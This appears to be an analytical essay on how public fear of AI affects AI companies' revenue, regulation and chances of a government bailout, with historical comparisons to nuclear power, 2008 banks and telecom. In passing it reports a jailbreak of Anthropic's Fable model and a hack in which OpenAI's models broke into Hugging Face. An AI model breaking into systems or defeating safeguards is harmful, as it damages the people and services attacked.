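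The direct cost to Anthropic was probably modest. At $50 billion a year, its entire revenue over the 19 days would have been about $2.6 billion, and it must have lost far less than that because its older models stayed on sale and Fable had been out for only three days. The greater harm was that customers and investors now knew the government could switch off Anthropic's best product in an evening, just as the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

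Other American labs suffered too. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) said foreign buyers might conclude that they should not build their future on American AI. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch", and the British government began to study the consequences of losing access to American models. Sacks had supported the order against Anthropic. But after the White House asked OpenAI to hold back its model, he warned that America was departing from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

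### Opposition to data centers

Local opposition has delayed more of the industry's construction than any AI law has. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, counted $18 billion of American data center projects blocked by opponents and $46 billion delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. In the following three months, it counted $98 billion blocked or delayed. The news outlet Heatmap counted at least 25 projects that developers cancelled in 2025 after local opposition, four times as many as in 2024.

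These totals overstate the loss, because a delayed project may still go ahead and a blocked one may move. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data center linked to Amazon, and the developer then pursued the project outside the city limits.

Baker blames Amodei's gloom for some of this opposition, but residents mostly complain about electricity bills, water, noise and property values. In Tucson, a desert city, the main issues were water and power. Worry about bills has some basis. The independent monitor of PJM, which runs the electricity grid in 13 states and Washington, D.C., estimated that data centers had added $9.3 billion to the cost of securing enough power for 2025–26. These objections don't depend on a fear of extinction, but a general dislike of AI may make residents less willing to accept a data center, so fear could be a secondary cause.

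### What the public thinks

Americans were worried about AI well before the extinction warnings of September 2026. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share who felt more concerned than excited about AI's growing use was 37 percent in 2021, 38 percent in 2022, 52 percent in 2023, 51 percent in 2024 and 50 percent in 2025. Only 10 percent were more excited than concerned in 2025.

Public concern about AI jumped in 2023, after both the release of ChatGPT and the labs' first prominent warnings about extinction, so either could have caused the increase. The labs have kept issuing warnings since then, but concern had not risen further by mid-2025, even after Amodei predicted in May that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs.

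When Pew asked people who saw high risks from AI why they did, the most common answer was that it would weaken human skills and relationships. The labs' leaders mainly warn about other dangers. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in August 2025, 71 percent of respondents worried that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 61 percent worried about its energy use. Executives have encouraged the worry about jobs, but people can also see reasons for it in layoffs and in their own work.

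Using AI may reassure people. The share of Americans who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, while AI use rose. But people who like AI are also more likely to use it, so the change doesn't prove that using AI made people less afraid.

Comparisons between countries also suggest that the labs' warnings are not the main cause of public fear. In 2025 Pew found that only 16 percent of South Koreans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 50 percent of Americans. The public relations firm Edelman found that 72 percent of people in China trusted AI, compared with 32 percent in the United States. Trust in government and hopes for economic growth also differ between countries, although Americans hear more from American executives.

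In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent of Americans preferred rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. Someone worried only about privacy could agree with that, so the result doesn't measure how many people fear extinction. The survey experiments described earlier show that reading about extinction makes people fear it somewhat more, but the polls suggest that most of the public's unease has other sources.

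### Bans and a lawsuit

Fear of superintelligence led directly to the most drastic AI bill before Congress. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, as Reason reported that November. The bill has not become law, but even a small chance of a ban is expensive for the labs. Anthropic is worth nearly $1 trillion, so if investors saw a 1 percent chance of a ban that made it worthless, its value would fall by about $10 billion.

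On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Companies that have given such warnings will find it hard to argue in court that the danger was unforeseeable.

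The plaintiffs still face obstacles. Private parties suing under California's unfair competition law must show that they lost money or property, and a leader's prediction does not prove that a particular practice is illegal. The warnings might even help the labs defend against any claim that they hid the danger. Meta's leaders mostly avoided such warnings, but that did not keep the company from being sued.

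### Who pays

Fear affects different parts of the AI industry differently. Google and Amazon belong in more than one column below because they build models, design chips and rent out computing power.

| Event | Anthropic | Other labs | Chipmakers and cloud firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| June withdrawal | Lost sales of its two best models | Could win its customers, but OpenAI soon had to delay its own model | Amazon risked losing money on its stake in Anthropic |
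| Foreign distrust of American AI | May lose customers | May lose customers | Cloud firms may lose customers, but chipmakers may sell more to countries building their own AI |
| Opposition to data centers | Less computing power to rent | Less computing power to rent or build | Delayed buildings and chip orders |
| Ban on superintelligence | Could not build its most ambitious models | Same | Would lose orders from their biggest customers |

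Chipmakers and cloud firms have little to gain from public fear of AI. Safety rules for models don't protect Nvidia from other chipmakers, and anything that slows AI development reduces its sales.

### Whether the labs treat fear as an asset

*Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Microsoft's Satya Nadella are trying to spread a more positive message about AI. The investor Baker has asked Amodei to do the same. They evidently see fear as bad for business, but their businesses differ from Anthropic's, and Anthropic could still gain from public fear if it hurts them more than it hurts Anthropic.

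Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to welcome every kind of public fear. Altman, Hassabis and Musk joined the calls for a slowdown in September 2026, but Altman and Amodei had by then softened their warnings about jobs, and Anthropic has pledged to cover the electricity price increases its data centers cause.

Anthropic clearly did not welcome fear that its safeguards had failed. In April it had presented Mythos as too dangerous to sell to the public. In June, after officials decided that Fable was dangerous too, it argued that the ability in question was "widely available from other models". Both statements could be true, because Fable had safeguards and the jailbreak had exposed only minor flaws.

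Amodei kept issuing warnings after June, although this made him a target. In September, a memo by one of Trump's political advisers circulated in the White House, portraying Amodei as a founder of a movement that "built the AI-doom pipeline". Curi and Caputo note that such attacks could worry investors before Anthropic's share sale. Amodei's persistence suggests that he either believes the warnings or expects to benefit from them later. Quick profit is an unlikely motive, since by then he knew that the government might respond to fear by taking his products off the market.

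## Whether fear makes a government rescue of AI companies more likely

The evidence that fear of AI has cost the labs money is about as visible as the evidence that it has made them money. The possibility of a government rescue is an unusual benefit because a company can profit from it even if no rescue happens, as long as lenders think the government would step in.

### How an expected rescue pays in advance

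Suppose a hypothetical AI company owes $100 billion and has a 10 percent chance of defaulting each year, and its lenders would lose 60 percent of their money in a default. The lenders lose 6 percent a year on average, so they charge about 6 percentage points more interest than they would charge a borrower who was certain to repay. If they believe the government would repay them in half of all defaults, that extra interest falls to about 3 points, which saves the company about $3 billion a year.

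| Chance of rescue, in the lenders' view | Extra interest they need | Yearly cost on $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | $6 billion |
| 50% | 3% | $3 billion |
| 60% | 2.4% | $2.4 billion |
| Certain | None | Nothing |

The company has a 59 percent chance of going five years without a default. In that case, it would have saved $15 billion and taxpayers would have paid nothing. Taxpayers would still have carried a risk with an expected cost of $3 billion a year, but no budget would show it because the government never promised a rescue.

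The mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac benefited from this effect. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2001 that such companies paid about 0.4 percentage points less interest on their long-term debt because lenders expected the government to rescue them. The reduction was much smaller than in the example because lenders already thought default unlikely, but the two companies owed more than a trillion dollars, so it still saved them a lot of money.

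Cheap borrowing also changes what a company builds. A data center that earns 4 percentage points more than a safe investment loses money if its loan costs 6 points more than the safe rate, but makes money if the loan costs only 3 points more. If lenders think the government would rescue only a company whose failure would hurt everyone, the company has a reason to keep borrowing until its failure would do that much harm.

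A lab could therefore gain from any fear that makes a rescue look more likely. In the example, each 10-percentage-point increase in the perceived chance of a rescue is worth $600 million a year to the lab.

### Four kinds of public help

Critics often call any public money that reaches an AI company a "bailout", but four kinds of help put taxpayers at risk in different ways.

| Kind of help | What the government does | What taxpayers risk |
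|---|---|---|
| Subsidy | Gives money or tax relief, whether or not the company is in trouble | The cost of the subsidy |
| Equity stake | Becomes a part owner | The value of the stake, though they gain if the company does well |
| Loan guarantee | Promises to repay lenders if the company cannot | Nothing unless it defaults, then perhaps a great deal |
| Bailout | Steps in to keep a failing company from collapsing | Whatever it takes, decided in a hurry |

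AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* defines a bailout much as the table does, as support that prevents a collapse, and says the US government has already started one. It lists federal investments in AI companies, tax credits for data centers, faster government adoption of AI and help with foreign sales. West (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that a bailout was "arguably already underway". But much of this support began while AI companies were raising money easily and there was no collapse to prevent, so by the institute's own definition most of the list is subsidy rather than a bailout.

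The idea of a covert bailout gives the critics a better argument. *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, 2026) takes the idea from Cheryl Block, a law professor who studied the rescue of American savings banks after the 1980s crisis. An overt bailout gives a struggling company cash or guarantees, while a covert one helps it through looser rules, tax relief or protection from competition, and hides who benefits. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2026), Matthew Scherer of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, gives the airlines as an example. Congress openly gave them money after the September 2001 attacks. When that was not enough, regulators let them merge, and passengers paid higher fares as a result.

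The idea of a disguised bailout is useful but hard to limit, since almost any rule that helps an industry could be one. One test is whether the government would have done the same for a healthy company.

### What fear brought other industries

The nuclear industry is the clearest case of companies getting public protection because their product was dangerous. In March 1957 a government study estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage. Private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor, and reactor makers told Congress they could not risk their companies on one accident. The Price-Anderson Act, passed that September, added $500 million of federal cover and capped total liability for an accident at the combined $560 million, which was 8 percent of the damage in the study's worst case.

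So fear of the technology itself did help the industry. It did so because Congress also badly wanted nuclear power, partly to stay ahead of the Soviet Union. Without that wish, fear could have led to a ban. Congress meant the act to last ten years but has kept renewing it, most recently until 2065. Congress has also moved most of the burden onto reactor owners, who must now pay into a shared fund after a serious accident.

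American chipmakers benefited from fear of Japan in the 1980s. Japanese companies had taken most of the market for memory chips, and Pentagon advisers warned that American weapons would come to depend on foreign suppliers. In 1986 Japan agreed to stop selling chips below cost and to open its own market. The next year 14 American companies formed SEMATECH, a research consortium that received about $100 million a year from the Defense Department.

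The chipmakers gained less than they had hoped. Most had already stopped making memory chips, so much of the profit from higher prices went to the Japanese companies, while American computer makers paid more for memory. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow later estimated that SEMATECH's members cut their own research spending by about 9 percent, which suggests that the shared research partly replaced work they would have paid for themselves. Some smaller chipmakers complained that the consortium served the large ones.

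In 2008 people feared a general collapse. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September, and the next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend the insurer AIG $85 billion. On 29 September the House of Representatives voted down a $700 billion rescue fund, and the Dow Jones index fell 777 points. The House passed a revised version four days later. Most of the companies repaid the money, so the fund eventually cost taxpayers only about $31 billion. The rescue depended on lawmakers believing that ordinary people would lose their savings and jobs if the banks failed, not on anyone liking the banks.

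In August 2025, the US government took a stake of about 10 percent in Intel for $8.9 billion, most of it money that Intel had expected to receive as grants. Intel was struggling, having lost nearly $19 billion the year before. Fear of China helped to justify the deal, because the most advanced chips mostly come from Taiwan, which China claims, and Intel was the only American company with a realistic chance of making them in the United States. The same fear had threatened Intel's leadership two weeks earlier, when President Trump demanded that its chief executive resign over his business ties to China.

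By contrast, the government rescued neither Global Crossing nor WorldCom in the telecom crash of 2000 to 2002, although millions of people used their networks. Telecom companies had borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable for internet traffic that took years to arrive. Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002. WorldCom followed in July with $107 billion in assets, the largest American bankruptcy until then.

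The American government could let WorldCom and Global Crossing fail because a bankruptcy court can keep a network running while lenders and shareholders take the losses. Those losses were enormous, but they did not set off a run on the banks. WorldCom had also lied about its profits, which made it an unattractive company to save. Fear of China did affect the sale of Global Crossing. Hutchison Whampoa, a Hong Kong company, withdrew its bid for part of the company after American security officials raised objections, and a Singaporean company bought control for $250 million.

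To get a government rescue, an AI company would need to resemble AIG, which the government rescued in 2008, more than WorldCom, which went bankrupt in 2002 without a rescue. Evidence that its failure would bring down other companies, or that no American company could replace it, would help more than its size.

### OpenAI and the word "backstop"

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer sent the White House a list of requests (Lehane, 2025). The largest was to extend a tax credit that Congress had created for chip factories to AI data centers, servers and electrical equipment. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025) reports that the credit was worth 35 percent of the investment. The letter described over $400 billion of planned investment in OpenAI's data centers. If all of it had qualified, the credit would have been worth $140 billion.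 Only part would have qualified, however, and much of the benefit would have gone to partners that own the buildings and chips.

Lehane also asked for grants, loans or loan guarantees for manufacturers of equipment such as transformers and cables. He justified all his requests in the letter with arguments about China and American industry. He warned of an "electron gap", because China had added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024 and the United States only 51. He did not argue in the letter that the government should pay because AI is dangerous.

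Nine days later, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the government could provide a "backstop" for financing AI chips. Asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she answered, "Exactly." According to Common Dreams' *Warning Against Taxpayer Bailout for Big Tech*, she said a guarantee could "drop the cost of the financing" and let OpenAI borrow more. This is the mechanism in the example above, except that her version needed an open promise from the government.

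Friar wrote on LinkedIn that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point", Gizmodo reported. The next day, Altman said that OpenAI did "not have or want government guarantees" for its data centers, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). He said OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees only for building chip factories in the United States. His denial did not contradict OpenAI's tax-credit request, which still stood, because a tax credit is a subsidy rather than a guarantee.

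Sacks, who was still the White House's AI adviser, also ruled out a federal bailout. Tangermann quotes his reason in *No Bailouts*: "If one fails, others will take its place." This is a good argument as long as several companies can build comparable models. But if a lab succeeded in using regulation to shut out rivals, as labs are accused of doing, fewer companies would be able to replace it. Tangermann reports that Sacks's promise alarmed investors further. If so, some of them had probably hoped for a rescue, though they might have been nervous for other reasons.

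Senator Elizabeth Warren did not believe the denials. In a letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2025), where she is the senior Democrat, she suggested that OpenAI might be trying to "entangle itself" with the economy so that the government would have to pay. She asked whether officials had planned any "explicit or implicit backstop". In a second letter, Warren (2026) wrote that OpenAI had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion over eight years, or $175 billion a year, when its annualized revenue was $20 billion. She calculated that even if OpenAI met its own forecasts from 2028, its revenue would fall up to $300 billion short.

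The calculation is rough because it leaves out revenue before 2028 and new money from investors, which would shrink the gap, and salaries and other costs, which would widen it. Warren is more convincing about the debts of OpenAI's partners. Companies such as Oracle and CoreWeave had borrowed nearly $100 billion to build data centers for OpenAI, so OpenAI's failure would hurt them and their lenders. But a company with big plans and little cash would make such deals even if nobody expected a rescue, so the deals are weak evidence that OpenAI made them to make a rescue more likely.

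### Proposals for public ownership

By mid-2026 the discussion had moved from loans to shares. On 5 June Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI And xAI* (Tech Times, 2026) describes a proposed Public Wealth Fund to which OpenAI would donate shares, and says Anthropic was not taking part. Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) points out that the government already owned parts of Intel and IBM, but that no law provided a way for it to take stakes in the labs.

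Altman then suggested that every leading AI company give 5 percent of its shares to a national fund, according to a Financial Times report that Moon (2026) summarizes in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*. OpenAI's 5 percent would have been worth about $42 billion.

In *AI Billionaires Want You to Save Them When They Need a Bailout*, the columnist Jim Hightower (2026) called the wealth fund a scheme to make the public responsible for the industry's losses. Once millions of citizens own part of OpenAI, a president who lets it fail has to explain to them why their shares are worthless. Lenders would notice this political pressure and might charge OpenAI lower interest.

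That effect is plausible but could hardly be the main reason for the offer. In the earlier example, raising lenders' estimate of the chance of a rescue from zero to 50% saved $3 billion a year. At that rate, OpenAI would need 14 years to earn back a gift of $42 billion. If the stake raised the expected chance of rescue by only 10 percentage points, OpenAI would need about 70 years. A company with much larger debts would recover the cost sooner, but winning goodwill and preventing Sanders's plan, which would have taken ten times as much, seem likelier motives.

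Public unease about AI played a part here. *'It would make 'em rich'* (Hale, 2026) reports Trump's argument that Americans would like AI better if they shared in its success. So far that unease has led a lab to offer to give away some of its shares, which is a cost to the lab. The lab could benefit later if part ownership made the government reluctant to let it fail.

Some conservatives dislike the idea for a different reason. Kyrylenko (2026), in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, objects that government stakes would concentrate economic power in Washington. A government that holds shares in OpenAI may also want a say in which customers the company serves, or may be lenient with the company when writing safety rules.

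### The autumn of 2026

The question became urgent when AI shares fell. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite lost 5.5 percent, which left it about 12 percent below its October record, The Next Web reported. Reuters attributed the fall to worries about financing, about the returns on AI spending, and about whether the Democrats' election victory would slow data center construction. The danger of AI itself was not among the reasons it gave.

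According to *AI's First Bailout* (Vighi, 2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then resigned after reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with someone suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence, which Huang disputes. Nvidia lost about $1 trillion of its market value in eleven days. On 23 November the board reinstated him, citing "input from senior levels of the United States government", and Trump told CNBC that he had "convinced them". The shares rose 31 percent in a day.

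Common Dreams' *‘Too Big to Fail’?* (2026) reported that critics saw this as the first government bailout of the AI industry. Sanders said that "Big Tech oligarchs", not taxpayers, should pay if AI companies fail. In *The NVIDIA Bailout* (2026), the investor and writer M.G. Siegler compared the episode to the quick fixes of the financial crisis, but admitted that one company is not the whole banking system.

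It was not a bailout in the ordinary sense. Nvidia was not in danger of bankruptcy, its lenders needed no help, and the government spent nothing. Shareholders gained because a president had interfered in a company's choice of leader. Nvidia is also a chipmaker rather than a frontier lab.

Lenders could still reasonably conclude from the episode that the White House would also act if a large AI borrower were about to default. Trump treated a fall in one company's shares as a problem for the government to solve, even though the company's leader faced questions about China. Fear of a crash seems to have outweighed fear of China, which had put Intel's chief executive at risk a year earlier.

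But the intervention did not stop the market from falling. According to Xinhua, the Nasdaq stood at 24,187 on 4 December, slightly below its close after the sell-off a month earlier. Restoring confidence in hundreds of billions of dollars of debt would take a lot of money, whereas a president can help to restore a chief executive with a few telephone calls.

### The campaign against a bailout

Senator Schiff published "No AI Company Is Too Big to Fail" in The Wall Street Journal that November. In a note about the article, Schiff (2026) told Congress to make clear that "there will be no taxpayer-funded bailout". He was willing to relax competition law for safety, though, and was a sponsor of the bill that would let labs agree to slow down. In a follow-up, *AI Isn’t Too Big to Fail* (2026), he said that $1 trillion had gone into AI in a year and that a financial crisis could follow if companies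 cannot repay their investors.

Adam Schiff planned a Senate resolution against AI bailouts, and Political Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that Democrats expect the message to appeal to voters who distrust AI. Representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters had already unveiled a House version in October. Luckey (2026), in *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies*, explains that the House version would send insolvent AI companies through the normal bankruptcy courts. The government would help workers, households and retirement funds directly, and companies would have to disclose more about their debts.

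Research and advocacy groups had already argued against a bailout. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report for Open Markets, Scherer warned that the AI boom increasingly looks like a speculative bubble and urged lawmakers to prepare to refuse a bailout. He argued in the Capitol Forum call that a technology can be revolutionary and still ruin its investors, as American railroads did in the 1870s. He also doubted that language models would ever automate much office work. That view looks less plausible after the progress of 2026, but his point about railroads does not depend on it.

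The Revolving Door Project, which monitors corporate influence on the executive branch, wants Democrats to refuse the industry public money under all circumstances (*RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout*, 2026). In *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026) blame the bank rescues for voters' disappointment with President Obama. The same few people wrote much of this material. Gyauch-Lewis of the Revolving Door Project and Scherer of Open Markets also wrote the article in The Nation about the permitting bill, so the three pieces are not independent judgments.

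That bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, passed the Senate in November and went to the House. It would put many of the AI industry's preferred energy policies into law and help companies build data centers. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer admit that it pledges no public money, but call it a covert bailout because it would protect AI companies from market discipline. The label doesn't fit well, because faster permits would have helped AI companies even when they were thriving, and OpenAI had asked for them in the October 2025 letter, before the crash. Faster permits would also do little for a company that cannot make its next loan payment.

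They also give a stronger example. In August the Securities and Exchange Commission signaled that certain data center debt would be exempt from important rules on packaging and selling loans. That makes it easier to sell the debt to other investors, such as insurers and pension funds. If many of them hold it, a default will hurt more people, and a future government will find it harder to refuse a rescue.

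Opposition also came from the right. In *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, Horowitz (2026) reminded conservatives that anger over the 2008 rescues helped create the Tea Party movement. With critics in both parties, an open bailout would be unpopular, but the 2008 bailout was unpopular too and still went ahead.

A promise made in good times not to rescue companies may not hold in a crisis. In 2008, officials refused to save Lehman and changed course within a day. Casar and Waters's resolution would not be binding and would leave existing powers to provide financial help in place. Such resolutions could still raise borrowing costs. If one reduced the expected chance of rescue from 50 to 40 percent, the company in the example would pay another $600 million a year to borrow.

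Lenders would take a refusal to rescue AI companies more seriously if the government could let the companies fail without serious economic damage. Vanderbilt Law School's *Congress Should Start Planning for a Potential AI Crash Now* presents a report that urges lawmakers to choose their policies before a crisis. The most useful preparation would be to find out who holds AI companies' debt and require large borrowers to show how customers could keep using their models during a bankruptcy. Scherer, in *The AI bubble could burst — and take the economy with it*, likewise combines a promise of no bailouts with more transparency and stronger financial safeguards.

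### Which fear would help

Fear of a crash is the kind of fear most likely to lead to a rescue, as it did for the banks. The Revolving Door Project cites the credit-rating agency Fitch, which named a fall in AI markets and the war with Iran as the two major short-term risks to finance in the third quarter of 2026. AI companies don't need to spread this fear, and most have reasons not to, since a lab that tells the public it may collapse will frighten its own lenders and customers first.

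Fear of China has mainly produced subsidies and equity stakes. It is easier for the labs to use because they can express it while sounding confident about their own business. It could also become a reason for a rescue. If a large lab failed, the government would probably block a Chinese buyer, as its security officials had discouraged the Hong Kong bidder for Global Crossing. With fewer buyers, the lab would sell for less and its lenders would lose more. But as long as several American labs can build comparable models, China's rise is a reason to support American AI in general rather than any one company.

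Fear of AI itself could help in two ways. The first is through limits on liability, like those in the Price-Anderson Act. On 12 November 2026 the White House urged federal agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer say this would protect AI developers from paying for hacks like the one in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The White House described the move as an update of aging rules. If agencies adopt such limits, the labs will have gained protection from paying for harm because their products can do serious damage. But the protection would be worth just as much to a lab that had never warned anyone about AI.

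Second, the government might not want a dangerous model in the hands of a bankrupt company. Underpaid staff could sell the model's weights, or a careless buyer could release them. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to secure Soviet nuclear weapons and keep Soviet weapons scientists employed, because it feared where both might end up. The government might take over a failed lab's models for the same reason. It could do that without repaying the lab's lenders or shareholders, so they should not count on a takeover to recover their money.

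However, fear of AI makes an ordinary bailout harder. Voters who think AI threatens their jobs or lives will not thank a politician who saves an AI company, and Siegler expected Huang's return to feed hostility to the industry. Fear also makes default more likely, since the government may ban a product or withdraw it overnight, as Anthropic learned in June. Suppose that, in the example, fear raises the yearly risk of default from 10 to 11 percent. Lenders would then have to raise their estimate of the chance of a rescue from 50 to nearly 55 percent for the company to keep paying the same interest. No published evidence shows that the labs' warnings have had that effect.

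### What a rescue would save

If a government decided to act, the models would be the easiest thing to save. A trained model is a set of files, and the failed company's creditors would want to keep selling access to it if customers paid more than it cost to run. A bankruptcy court can allow that during the search for a buyer. Businesses might need temporary help to keep a service running, but this would cost far less than repaying the company's debts.

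Data centers are a harder case than telecom networks because chips age quickly. Scherer says each generation is productive for two or three years, perhaps up to five or six, whereas fiber-optic cable lasts for decades. If a bankruptcy takes two years and assets lose value evenly, chips that last five years lose 40 percent of their value in that time, and cable that lasts 25 years loses 8 percent. The telecom companies' buyers got networks that were useful for years, while buyers of idle AI chips might get very little. Lenders would then lose more and press harder for a rescue, but the chips would be a poor purchase for taxpayers. The buildings and their power connections would keep their value better.

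A general crisis could start with the lenders, as in 2008. Scherer expects many data center loans to come due around 2029 and 2030. If the losses fell mostly on rich investors and profitable technology companies, the government could decline to rescue them, as it did with WorldCom. That would be harder if banks, insurers and pension funds held the loans, but the government could then protect the banks and pension savers directly, as Casar and Waters propose for retirement funds, without rescuing any AI company.

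Private companies may also take on some of the risk. In July 2026 Nvidia was considering a guarantee of $250 billion for OpenAI's planned data center campus in Ohio, plus $350 billion to finance chips, according to Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*. Critics called the arrangement circular because Nvidia would be supporting a customer so that it could buy Nvidia's chips. Such a guarantee would keep the first losses away from taxpayers, but it would also make OpenAI's lenders depend on a company whose share price the president has already shown he wants to protect.

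A rescue need not help shareholders, who have the weakest claim. When the government took over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008, it made sure their lenders were repaid, but their shareholders lost nearly everything. If the rescue of an AI lab followed that pattern, its founders and staff, who hold shares, would benefit from years of cheap borrowing before the crash but then lose most of the value of their shares.
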